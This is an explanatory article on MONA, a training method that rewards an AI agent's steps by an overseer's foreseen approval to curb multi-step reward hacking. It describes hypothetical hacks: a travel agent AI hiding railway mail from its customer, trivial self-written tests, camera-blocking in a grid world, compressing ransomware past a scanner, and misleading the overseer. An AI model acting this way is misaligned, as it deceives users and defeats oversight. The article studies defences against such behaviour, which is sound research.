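# Non-myopic approval: rewarding an AI agent's steps for their foreseen usefulness

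## Why reward each step for its foreseen usefulness

Non-myopic approval is a training signal for AI agents that carry out tasks in many steps. At each step, an overseer estimates how much the step improves the prospects of the whole task, without seeing what happens afterwards, and training uses this estimate as a reward. The overseer may be a person, an AI model, or people working with the help of models. The signal usually comes paired with myopic optimisation, a deliberately short-sighted training method that credits each step only with its own reward, never with anything that follows. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gave the pairing its present name, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The hope is that agents trained this way will follow long plans only where the overseer can see why the plan is good.

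The reasons for wanting such agents lie in how agents ordinarily learn.

### How ordinary training rewards preparation

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called an *agent*, by trial and feedback. The agent acts and may receive a *reward*, which is a number. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each situation. Training changes the policy so that actions that lead to high rewards become more likely.

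Suppose a customer asks a travel agent AI for a train ticket to a wedding. The AI works in three steps. It looks up the invitation in the customer's mail to find the time and place, compares connections, and buys a ticket. A *step* is one unit of the agent's output, and it ends when a reward arrives or when the environment responds with something the agent can react to, such as a list of trains. The company behind the agent gives it a *task reward* of 1 if it has bought a ticket and the customer hasn't objected by the evening, and 0 otherwise. Looking up the invitation and comparing connections earn nothing by themselves.

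The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole episode. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The *value function* gives the expected return from any situation if a given policy acts from there on. Suppose the agent's policy ends with an acceptable ticket 80% of the time when it has read the invitation, since good trains sometimes sell out, and 30% of the time when it has guessed the date. Then the expected return is 0.81 × 0.8, or about 0.65, for reading the invitation and about 0.24 for guessing.

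So training ought to favour reading the invitation, although that step earned no reward itself. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to a later reward. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) counts it among the hardest parts of learning to make sequential decisions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of RL for language models, describes it as the field's shared bottleneck, because the only feedback is often whether the task was completed at the end.

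Ordinary RL handles the problem by crediting each step with the rewards that follow it. Written out, it looks for the policy whose action aᵢ in each situation sᵢ makes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected v(sᵢ₊₁)

as large as possible, where r is the reward for the present step and v is the discounted sum of everything after it. Practical systems approximate this in different ways. Many agents built on language models use something cruder, as *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) reports: the training algorithm computes one score for the whole sequence and applies it to every step. Either way, an early step gains from a good ending.

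Now suppose that instead of reading the invitation in the customer's mailbox, the agent happens to set up a filter that archives every message from the railway. It then buys the first ticket it finds, for a train that arrives after the ceremony. The customer never sees the confirmation and doesn't object, so the reward is 1. Because the filter works whatever the agent buys, the expected return of the first step is now the full 0.81, which is above 0.65, and training shifts the policy towards setting up filters. This is the same calculation that made reading the invitation worthwhile, and it has no term for whether the first step helped the customer or only kept him from objecting.

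### Two kinds of reward hacking

The filter is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent achieves a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. It is possible because the measured reward (a ticket and no complaint) differs from the intended goal (the customer at the wedding). The two barely differ in chess, where the rules define winning exactly, but nobody knows how to write down a reward that matches the designer's intention in dialogue or open-ended computer work. Farquhar and colleagues expect reward hacking to get worse as RL improves, because a better optimiser is better at finding the policies with the highest return, and if the reward differs at all from the intention, those policies will tend not to do quite what the designer wanted.

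They divide reward hacking into two kinds. In *single-step* reward hacking, the agent takes one undesired action that is itself highly rated. Their example is sycophancy, where a chatbot tells a user what the user already believes and the user gives the answer a high score. That score doesn't depend on any earlier or later action. In *multi-step* reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy whose high return depends on at least two steps, each of them necessary. The mail filter is an example, because a filter without a ticket earns 0, and a late ticket without a filter brings an angry customer and also earns 0.

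Multi-step hacks are harder to catch than single-step ones, partly because there are many more sequences of actions than single actions. An early step can also spoil the evaluation of a later one, which is all the filter does. And a long run of steps can take the agent into situations no person has seen before, where nobody has a good sense of what a given action will lead to. In *MONA*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that the designer can make each step small enough to have little effect on the world by itself. They acknowledge that all this is an assumption. If single actions are easier to judge than long plans, and single-step hacks do less harm, then an agent that can only hack in single steps is an improvement, even though it still hacks.

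### Why noticing comes first

Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by patching. They notice the bad behaviour, change the reward so that it stops reinforcing it, and train again. The travel company could penalise mail filters only after finding out about them, and the person best placed to report them is the user whose mail is being filtered, who may not know that any is missing.

Farquhar and colleagues list four assumptions behind patching: the overseer can tell that a sequence of actions was bad, the designers can find a fix that removes the fault without breaking the agent, they can switch off the old agent and replace it with the new one, and they can do all this before serious harm occurs. The last three concern engineering and speed, and they help only if the first holds.

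Go shows how the first can fail. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood its strength only after the game. No human overseer could have predicted how good it was. That did no harm in Go, because the reward for winning is exactly right. Where the reward may be wrong, an overseer who cannot follow the agent's strategy cannot tell whether the agent has found something good that people had missed or has reached a situation where the reward no longer matches what anyone wants.

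Automatic monitoring does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make money with a computer, which discovers that it can email ransomware. A basic scanner of outgoing code catches the ransomware. Suppose the developers then use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary RL. The agent may stop sending ransomware, or it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Either change removes the penalty, but only compressing the code keeps the money coming in. Farquhar and colleagues compare this practice to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic. When they wrote the paper in January 2025, they did not think the danger was pressing, because they judged that developers could still detect and patch the reward hacking seen at the time. They offered MONA as preparation for agents whose strategies people can no longer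 follow.

The alternative is to change where an agent's foresight comes from. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two sources in their blog post. Under "foresight-via-optimization", the training algorithm credits earlier steps for later rewards and reinforces whatever works, whether or not anyone understands it. Under "foresight-via-reward", a person or model takes the future into account when deciding how much to reward a step.

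Myopic optimisation removes the first source. In the train example, the undeserved reward of 1 at the end no longer reinforces the step that set up the filter, but a reward earned honestly no longer reinforces looking at the invitation either. Every first step earns a task reward of 0, so an agent trained on that alone has no reason to prepare. The overseer therefore has to provide the incentive by rating each step. They rate looking up the date of the wedding highly because it plainly helps, and give archiving mail from the railway a low rating because it doesn't seem to help anybody reach a wedding. The overseer doesn't need to suspect a trick to give that low rating, as long as they see no good reason for the filter.

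That last point separates the approach from better detection. The MONA paper describes a spotlight that covers the strategies people understand. Research on *scalable oversight*, which helps people evaluate work they could not evaluate unaided, tries to widen the beam, while MONA tries to remove the agent's incentive to leave it. This protection fails, though, if the agent presents the filter as a way to keep the inbox tidy before a busy journey and the overseer believes it. The filter then gets a high rating, and the multi-step hack becomes a single-step one that exploits the overseer's judgement.

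### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The idea is about a decade older than its current name. In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Paul Christiano proposed an alternative to building machines that pursue goals. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh is supposed to rate actions by their expected consequences, but Arthur never searches for outcomes himself.

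This arrangement can do no better than the weaker of Arthur and Hugh, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them. In chess, he plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the good moves. Christiano argues that this still has advantages over Hugh playing himself, because Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical. Hugh need not be present, since Arthur predicts what he would say, and the predicted Hugh can have hours, assistants and powerful computers for a decision that Arthur must make in a second. Hugh can also judge small internal choices, such as which line of play to explore next, and a system that combines billions of them may end up much smarter than he is. Christiano also expected overseer and agent to become more capable together, with each generation of agents helping to oversee the next.

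Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much is at stake as well as how the actions rank. Arthur is considering driving over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, Arthur gets the highest expected rating by driving, because driving is the best action 99 times in 100. Under this scheme, a fatal crossing gets the same 0 as needless caution. Christiano wanted Hugh to rate the crossing by what Arthur knew at the time, and to penalize a fatal mistake far more than excess caution.

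The approach seemed safer because its errors should stay small. If Hugh gets bored and rates carelessly, Arthur works half-heartedly, whereas a badly specified goal could produce a machine that works against its users and hides it. Christiano did not know whether such agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer, or whether examples alone could convey what approval is. He thought the most important question was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it.

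He later placed the design in a family he called *act-based agents*, together with agents that imitate what the user would do and agents that learn the user's preferences about the task at hand. They all serve the user's short-term preferences about what to do next, and their shared drawback is that they have only as much foresight as the user. He also turned the thought experiment into a concrete training scheme, in which approval became a reward in the ordinary technical sense. The system carries out most of its actions without having them scored, but occasionally a human operator, with automated assistants, scores a description of an action that the system has not carried out. Training then favours actions that would score well.

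The insistence on cutting off later reward also appeared in writing on process-based supervision. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought, argued for systems whose individual reasoning steps people supervise directly. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, took up the idea under the name "process-based supervision" and credited it mainly to Christiano. The clearest statement of Karnofsky's version is in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* by Steven Byrnes, a sceptic who needed a 7,000-word exchange of comments to work out what Karnofsky meant. In this version, the AI thinks in isolation and proposes a step. An auditor sometimes judges the proposal before anyone acts on it, and the resulting training update covers only the AI's thinking since the end of the previous step. No training signal passes through a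 period in which real actions play out. Byrnes agreed that this avoids reinforcing harmful behaviour that nobody has noticed, but he feared that it would leave advanced systems unable to do anything significant.

The term "process supervision" has caused confusion because it also covers work with a different purpose. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes a model that is rewarded for each correct step of a mathematical solution. Ordinary RL can still credit such rewards to earlier steps. An agent trained that way learns to take steps that both look right and lead to a high final score, so it still has a reason to set up hacks. MONA restricts both where each step's reward comes from and how far back training carries it.

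When MONA appeared, Byrnes asked whether it was the idea he had written about. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, replied in the comments under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues that it was. Shah was fairly sure he had learned the idea from Christiano or Christiano's posts, and also from the researcher Jonathan Uesato, who he thought had learned it from Christiano too. The other authors learned it from Shah or Uesato. The paper added a formal statement of the method and experiments in three small environments. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) has since reproduced and extended one of those environments.

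Christiano's list of resources for the imagined Hugh includes hindsight, but MONA rules it out. The overseer may commission research or run a forecasting exercise, but may not look at what the action led to, since a rating based on results would bring back the incentive that myopic optimisation removed. The plan therefore depends entirely on the overseer's foresight, which raises three questions. What must an overseer be able to judge about a step before its results are known? Where can approval come from when people cannot rate every step themselves and many of the convenient substitutes draw on outcomes? How does the method fail when the overseer knows too little, or when the agent has learned what the overseer likes to hear?

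## How approval is combined with the task reward in training

The designer adds a numerical approval score to the task reward for each step. Training then teaches the agent to choose the action with the highest sum at each step separately.

### From the ordinary objective to the MONA objective

Written out in full, the objective of ordinary RL is:

π(sᵢ) = argmaxₐ ( r(sᵢ, a) + E[ γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱ r(s_T, a_T) ] )

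Here π(sᵢ) is the action that the policy π picks in situation sᵢ, and argmaxₐ means the action a that maximizes the expression after it. As before, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. T is the last step of the episode. E is the expected value, an average over everything still uncertain, such as how the environment will respond. The whole bracket after E is the value of the next situation, v(sᵢ₊₁).

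Myopic optimisation deletes the bracket:

π(sᵢ) = argmaxₐ r(sᵢ, a)

This amounts to setting γ to 0, or to ending every episode after one step. The MONA objective of Farquhar and colleagues puts the overseer's estimate where the value used to be:

π(sᵢ) = argmaxₐ ( rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a) )

The task reward is rᴵ (I for "instantaneous") and the approval is rᴬ. A designer whose environment already has a reward can use it as rᴵ and only needs to supply rᴬ.

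Training adds the approval to the task reward, so the two have to be on the same scale. Suppose a programming agent can hand in an untested program at once for a task reward of 0.5, or spend the step writing tests, which brings no task reward. An overseer who gives 0.3 for writing tests and 0 for handing in the program has ranked the two steps correctly, but still trains the agent to skip the tests, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. The approval for writing tests has to exceed the approval for handing in the program by more than 0.5. Ratings therefore have to reflect how much a step adds to later success, as they did for Christiano's agent at the bridge.

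### What separates approval from task reward

To the training algorithm, approval is simply more reward. The two differ in how people obtain them and in what they may contain.

The task reward comes from the environment or from a program the designer has attached to it, such as one that counts passed tests. It measures what a step has achieved. David Lindner, a co-author of the MONA paper, explained in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan that this is often nothing for the intermediate steps of a long task. Approval comes from the overseer and reflects how useful they expect the step to be later. The designer can leave approval out for tasks that need no preparation.

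Training can use recorded steps, so a research team acting as overseer can take a week to decide whether a step was sensible, even if the task has already finished, as long as they don't look up how it finished. This restriction rules out some popular ways of rating steps automatically, such as continuing the task many times from a given step and scoring the step by how often the attempts succeed. The task reward has no such restriction and may depend, for example, on the result of running the agent's code.

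In practice, reviewers often give approval and the task reward as a single score. A reviewer who gives a set of tests 7 out of 10 doesn't report how many points are for correctness and how many are for the tests' later use. The objective contains only the sum, so nobody has to separate the two, and Farquhar and colleagues did not separate them in their experiments with language models. Their related-work section also cites research that found foresight in ordinary human feedback, so that feedback may already include some approval that nobody asked for. Lindner made a similar point about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training chatbots on people's ratings. Developers typically optimise one response at a time, which in his view makes the method "kind of MONA already".

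The distinction still matters in designing the score. A rating that covers only whether tests are correct contains little foresight, so it gives the agent little reason to write tests that will be useful later.

### An example with tests and code

Suppose a company wants a function that counts the days between two dates. Nobody has written tests for it, so an agent first writes ten tests and then writes the function. The agent's task reward is the share of its own tests that the function passes.

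Thorough tests cover leap years, month ends and dates in the wrong order. Trivial tests use the same date twice, so the right answer is always 0. Each trivial test is correct, but a useless function that always returns 0 would pass all ten. The overseer reads the tests before the agent has written the function. The overseer doesn't suspect a trick, but gives the thorough tests an approval score of 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.6 because ten tests of the same kind seem less useful. The agent is a mediocre programmer and later gets a task reward of 0.6 with the thorough tests and 1.0 with the trivial ones.

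Without discounting, ordinary RL credits choosing thorough tests with 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 and choosing trivial tests with 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6, so it favours trivial tests. With the same ratings and task reward, myopic optimisation compares only 0.8 with 0.6, so it favours thorough tests.

Better ratings could also fix the problem under ordinary RL if they differed by enough. Trivial tests bring 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 more in later reward, so the gap in approval would have to exceed 0.4, but it is now 0.2. The overseer could lower the rating for trivial tests to below 0.4, or the designer could more than double the weight of approval. (At exactly double, both choices total 2.2.) But somebody can know that the threshold is 0.4 only if they know how much extra reward the hack brings, which means they have already found it. Myopic optimisation doesn't require this knowledge, because any approval gap in the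 right direction is enough.

Giving the ratings a low weight can also make the problem worse. In the test-writing experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the reward for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the reward for the code. With that weight, the totals in the invented example become 0.68 for thorough tests and 1.06 for trivial ones. To reverse that order, the overseer would have to rate thorough tests more than 4 points above trivial ones, on a scale that ends at 1. Myopic optimisation still favours thorough tests, because it compares only the weighted ratings, which are 0.08 for thorough tests and 0.06 for trivial ones.

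Discounting can partly solve this problem. Ordinary RL favors the trivial tests only while 0.4γ is greater than 0.2, so any γ below 0.5 would remove the hack. But it would also make honest preparation hardly worthwhile, because a reward two steps away would count for less than a quarter of its value.

Which tests ordinary RL favours also depends on the agent's skill. If its function passed 90% of the thorough tests, writing them would score higher than writing trivial ones, by 1.7 to 1.6. But the agent practises on the tests it writes, so if training moves it towards trivial tests early on, it may never get enough practice on the thorough ones to reach 90%.

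Filan asked Lindner what happens if the overseer rates trivial and comprehensive tests equally, so that the first step's reward gives the model no reason to prefer either. Lindner answered that the outcome depends on what the model tends to do anyway, and he expected it not to start with trivial tests. Filan was unconvinced because trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write. Lindner agreed that a reward for simplicity could probably bring back the hack, and said his team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. In their experiment, a language model rated the tests. Although it was told to judge correctness, Lindner believed it also favoured more comprehensive tests. He considered this a fair imitation of a person with a rough sense that repeating the same test ten times is odd, but the example works only if the ratings reflect that sense.

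### How an update works

A *policy-gradient* algorithm adjusts a neural network to make actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse. Farquhar and colleagues change the recorded data that goes into this update, but not the update itself.

The agent first works through whole episodes as usual, writing tests and then a function for those tests, while the training program stores every situation, action and reward. The program then splits each episode into two single-step episodes. The first starts with the assignment and ends with the tests, and the second starts with the assignment and the tests and ends with the function. The program adds the approval to each step's reward, unless the environment's reward already includes it, and runs the normal update on these short episodes.

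Suppose the agent writes thorough tests half the time. In ordinary RL, the average return from the first step is 1.5. Trivial tests return 0.1 more than that and thorough tests 0.1 less, so the update makes trivial tests more likely. After the cut, the average is 0.7 and thorough tests return 0.1 more than that, so the update makes thorough tests more likely.

Many policy-gradient algorithms use a second network to predict the return from each situation, and the cut has to apply to these predictions too. Unless the algorithm treats the episode as finished once the tests are written, it could add the predicted reward for the function to the reward for the tests, which would restore the incentive to write trivial tests.

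The agent still learns to program, because training on its second step makes functions that pass more of its own tests more likely. If those tests are trivial, the update reinforces the function that always returns 0. Myopic optimisation makes this rarer by making trivial tests less likely, but it doesn't correct the second step when the tests are trivial.

For small problems, Farquhar and colleagues use *value iteration*, which computes a table of values for every situation by working backwards from the end. Each pass extends the agent's planning by one step. A single pass with approval added to the reward gives the MONA objective. Using as many passes as the episode has steps gives ordinary RL, and numbers in between give intermediate planning horizons.

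### Why reward shaping does not remove the hack

Adding rewards for useful-looking steps is an old practice called *reward shaping*, and Farquhar and colleagues describe non-myopic approval as a form of it. Shaping helps an agent learn when the task reward is rare, but the agent can also learn to collect the added rewards without completing the task. For example, a simulated cyclist that gets a small reward for every metre towards a destination, and no penalty for riding away from it, can keep collecting rewards by riding in a loop.

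Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the following term whenever the agent moves from s to the next situation s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the cyclist now loses as much reward riding away from the goal as they gained riding toward it, so a full loop adds no net reward. Ng and colleagues showed that some well-known reward-shaping bugs come from added rewards that lack this form.

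The proof that the best policy stays the same is a matter of adding up. Over an episode that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T, the discounted terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential at the end of an episode is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

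Applied to the tests, with no discounting and a potential of 0 at the start and the end, the overseer's ratings become the potentials of the situations in which the agent has written its tests:

| Tests | Shaping for the tests | Task reward for the function | Shaping for the function | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | +0.8 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Trivial | +0.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

Trivial tests earn 0.4 more reward, the same margin as with no ratings. Harsher ratings don't help, because a potential of −100 for trivial tests would subtract 100 from the agent's reward at the first step and add 100 back at the second.

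A designer who trusts the task reward will want this guarantee, because it ensures that hints cannot make the agent prefer worse behaviour. But if the task reward favours a hack, the hints cannot change that either. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward carries this guarantee without further assumptions about the task. Plain approval is a different kind of added reward because the 0.8 is not taken back after the second step, so a gap of more than 0.4 could change the agent's choice under ordinary RL.

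Under myopic optimisation, the later deduction does not affect the first step, so the agent compares 0.8 with 0.6 and writes thorough tests. At the second step, the deduction is 0.8 whatever function the agent writes, so only the task reward affects its choice of function. The approval term therefore determines which tests the agent writes, although it cannot change the best policy under ordinary RL.

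Approval can also determine the choice badly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their objective leads to the highest possible return if the approval for each step equals the value of the next situation under an optimal policy. The proof is short because an optimal policy maximises exactly the sum of the present reward and that value. They present this as evidence that MONA can, in principle, find the best policy for any task, but the return in the theorem is the one measured by the task reward. If the agent can earn at most 0.6 with thorough tests, the theorem calls for approvals of 0.6 for thorough tests and 1.0 for trivial ones, so training favours the hack again. Filan noted that approval of this sort recreates normal RL. The overseer has to estimate progress towards a working function, even where the task reward measures something else.

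### What the agent still has an incentive to influence

A theorem about *causal influence diagrams* extends the argument beyond two-step examples. In these diagrams, an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. One node represents the agent's decision, and *utility nodes* represent the rewards that the objective adds up.

Tom Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* in *Agent Incentives* (2021). Roughly, an agent has such an incentive over something if it could achieve a higher utility by controlling it. A diagram with one decision allows an incentive over X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. If there is such a path, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers filled into the diagram.

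In the example, the choice of tests influences the tests, which influence the function, which influences the task reward. Ordinary RL counts that reward when it trains the choice of tests, so a path leads from the choice through the function to a utility node, and the agent can gain by choosing tests that make an easy function possible. Under the MONA objective, the tests still influence the function, but the function's reward no longer counts towards the choice of tests. The only path to a reward that counts runs from the choice through the tests to their approval.

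For the general case, Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram in which the current action aᵢ directly affects the situation sᵢ. According to their theorem, a MONA agent has a control incentive over sᵢ, the current task reward rᴵᵢ and the current approval rᴬᵢ, but not over any later situation or reward. An agent trained with ordinary RL has a control incentive over all of them.

The proof applies the path test twice. In ordinary RL, every later reward rⱼ is a utility node at the end of the path

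aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

so every situation and reward along the way passes the test. Under the MONA objective, the paths aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴵᵢ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴬᵢ give the agent incentives over the current situation, task reward and approval. Later rewards are not utility nodes for this decision, and no arrow leads from a later node back to one that is. Everything after the current step therefore fails the test.

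The conclusion depends on the diagram being accurate. *Agent Incentives* stresses that a diagram has to reflect the full causal structure of the environment, and gives two diagrams of the same situation, only one of which shows the incentives correctly. If the overseer waits to see how many tests the function passes before rating the tests, the diagram gains an arrow from the result to the approval, which creates a path through the function to a utility node. The agent can then gain again by preparing an easy function, even though the training horizon is still one step.

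The theorem also leaves the agent with an incentive to influence its current approval, which it can do by writing better tests or by misleading the overseer about the tests.

### Hacks that training did not reward

An agent can do things it has no incentive to do. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee the absence of multi-step reward hacking, even with perfect optimisation.

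A hack can arise by accident if the step that prepares it happens to look good. Suppose the overseer likes short, readable tests and rates trivial ones above thorough ones. Training then makes trivial tests more common, and at the second step the agent learns to return 0. The agent ends up carrying out the hack even though it had no incentive to prepare it. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for hacks. They argue that long strategies that look good but aren't are hard to find in the real world, and that a myopic agent is very unlikely to find them without planning. They acknowledge that relying on this judgement about the world prevents a straightforward proof that myopic optimisation rules out a class of hacks.

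The agent may also have habits from earlier training. A language model trained only to predict the next word can write a coherent paragraph because it has learned from people who plan theirs. Similarly, an agent can follow a plan over many steps even if each training update was based on only one. Farquhar and colleagues, crediting the AI researcher Richard Ngo, add that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", that character may lead it to pursue hacks that its RL training never encouraged. Filan related this to the common distinction between *outer misalignment*, where training rewards bad behaviour, and *inner misalignment*, where a model has bad goals from the start and hides them during training. Lindner agreed that MONA mostly addresses outer misalignment.

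Whether training removes such a habit depends on how much work the habit takes. Farquhar and colleagues expect opaque strategies to take extra work and earn no extra approval. That fits the travel agent's mail filter, which takes a step that doesn't help buy a ticket, but not the trivial tests, which take less work than thorough ones. For the tests, only the 0.2 difference in the overseer's ratings discourages the habit.

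In one experiment, such pressure was enough to make an agent unlearn a hack. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then get reward for pushing both in. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to know whether MONA merely steers an agent away from discovering hacks or also changes what training reinforces, so they began training with a policy that already used this hack every time. The agent learned to push in a single box instead, in about as many training steps as an agent that started from scratch. They plotted the best of three runs and report that the others looked much the same.

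The approval in this experiment came from a computed policy that already performed the task as intended, so the intended behaviour received more approval than blocking the camera. A human overseer would have to make that judgement from their own understanding of the task.

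## What the overseer must be able to judge

An overseer who rates a MONA agent's steps has to correctly rank the actions the agent could take in a given situation, because training compares those actions with each other. The overseer doesn't need to foresee how the whole task will turn out. How hard the ranking is depends on what the ratings measure. One natural choice is to predict the reward the agent will end up with, but that brings back multi-step hacks.

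### The order of the actions and the gaps between them

Suppose the agent can choose between actions a and b in situation s. Under the MONA objective, training favours a if

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a) > rᴵ(s, b) + rᴬ(s, b)

If neither action a nor action b earns immediate task reward, only the order of their approvals matters. The agent chooses a whether the overseer rates a and b at 0.8 and 0.6, 0.61 and 0.6, or 8 and −3. If b earns immediate task reward and a doesn't, the approval for a must exceed the approval for b by more than that reward, as with the agent that could hand in an untested program.

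Ranking actions correctly is enough only if each action always gets the same rating in situations that look the same to the agent. Otherwise training compares average ratings, so the sizes of the ratings matter, as they did in Christiano's bridge example. Wider gaps between ratings also reduce the number of ratings needed. Suppose each rating varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. Telling two actions apart with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) takes about 8 ratings of each if their average ratings differ by 0.2, and about 3,200 of each if they differ by 0.01.

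The overseer can add any amount to its ratings or subtract any amount from them, as long as the amount is the same for every action in that situation. Say the travel agent AI has a 50% chance of buying an acceptable ticket before its first step. Reading the invitation raises this to 80%, and guessing the date lowers it to 30%. The overseer could rate these steps by the resulting chances, 0.8 and 0.3, or by the changes, +0.3 and −0.2. The gap is 0.5 either way, so the agent learns the same thing. Likewise, a reviewer who is generous on easy assignments and harsh on hard ones does no damage, provided they apply one standard within each assignment.

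This freedom ends once training adds up the ratings of several steps. Suppose the agent's chance of success is 0.7. It can finish the task now, which the overseer rates at 1.0, or it can first tidy its notes twice, which the overseer rates at 0.9 each time. Myopic optimisation favours finishing now, because 1.0 is more than 0.9. Training that adds up the ratings favours delay, because 0.9 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.8 is more than 1.0. If the overseer instead rates each step by how much it changes the chance of success, finishing now scores 0.3 and delaying scores 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.3, so delaying has no advantage.

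The intermediate estimates cancel here, as the potentials did in reward shaping. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) use the same cancellation in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, which studies agents that learn from experts. They score each action by its immediate cost plus the change in expected future cost, and over a whole episode these scores add up to the ordinary total cost minus a constant. So a designer who extends the optimisation horizon beyond one step has to check which kind of rating the overseer has been giving, even though it made no difference with a one-step horizon.

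### Who carries on after the step

How useful a step is depends on who acts next. Suppose the customer also has a tight budget. The table gives invented probabilities of getting him to the wedding within budget after each of three possible first steps.

| First step | The overseer carries on | The present agent carries on | An ideal agent carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at direct trains | 80% | 70% | 80% |
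| Compare all 400 connections | 30% | 80% | 85% |
| Write to the other guests about a group fare | 60% | 10% | 95% |

The overseer would lose patience long before the 400th connection. The present agent is patient enough but writes tactless letters. The best first step is different in each column, so two overseers with perfect foresight can disagree about it simply because they imagine different people finishing the job.

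Farquhar and colleagues consider it especially safe for the overseer to imagine finishing the task themselves, but also very restrictive, because the overseer then approves only of plans they could carry out. They expect that it will often be better for the overseer to assume that the agent carries on, without looking at what it actually does, because people can judge many plans they could neither devise nor execute. Lindner, for example, said that he finds research proposals far easier to evaluate than to come up with, and that he sometimes tells a student that somebody should definitely pursue an idea he himself would never have had.

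To rate a step by its usefulness to the present agent, the overseer must know what that agent is good at, and this changes during training. If the agent learns to write better letters, a rating based on its earlier 10% success rate becomes too low. Rating the step by its usefulness to an ideal agent avoids this problem, but it encourages the present agent to write to the guests while it still fails nine times in ten. These attempts give the agent practice in negotiating, so the loss may be temporary.

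The choice also affects how the overseer judges hacks. An overseer who imagines buying the ticket themselves would buy one that arrives on time, so they would have no use for a filter that hides the railway's mail. But the same assumption can mislead an overseer who programs well. They would write a correct function whether the tests were thorough or trivial, so they might conclude that the tests hardly matter. The tests matter a great deal if an agent will write the function and will settle for whatever passes.

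### How good the agent can become

Farquhar and colleagues prove that approval taken from an optimal policy yields an optimal policy. They also prove a theorem for an overseer who is an expert but not necessarily optimal. If the approval for a step is the value of the next situation under the expert's own policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every situation.

The proof takes a few lines. Let π be the expert's policy and V(s) the return to expect if the expert acts from situation s onwards. Write s′ for the next situation and s″ for the one after it. If the agent takes action a and the expert does everything after that, the expected return, without discounting, is

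Q(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

The last term is the approval, so the MONA objective picks the action with the highest Q. Call this action m(s). The expert's own choice π(s) was among the options, so

Q(s, m(s)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) = V(s)

Letting the agent take one step and the expert the rest is therefore at least as good as leaving everything to the expert. The same is true in the next situation, so the expert can hand over the next step as well, and the one after that, until the agent does the whole task:

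V(s) ≤ rᴵ(s, m(s)) + E[V(s′)] ≤ rᴵ(s, m(s)) + E[ rᴵ(s′, m(s′)) + V(s″) ] ≤ … ≤ return of the agent

Textbooks call this argument the policy improvement theorem. It applies, for example, to an expert who always books by phone out of habit and gets a good seat 60% of the time, although he knows the website would get him one 80% of the time. An agent that imitates him will phone, but one that learns from his ratings will use the website.

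But the agent finds only improvements that would help even if the expert did the rest. Writing to the wedding guests helps only if somebody then negotiates with the railway, and an expert who never negotiates has no use for forty replies. Sun and colleagues point out more generally that an agent that follows an expert's value function one step at a time will match the expert but may stay far from the best policy. The same limit rules out the mail filter, because the filter helps only if somebody then buys a bad ticket, which the expert wouldn't do. The theorem applies equally to a brilliant two-step plan and a two-step hack, since the expert would finish neither.

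The theorem guarantees only that an agent correcting an expert one step at a time becomes no worse than the expert. How much better it can become is an open question. Filan suggested testing this by training a Go program with approval taken from the value function of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur.

### Predicting reward and judging progress

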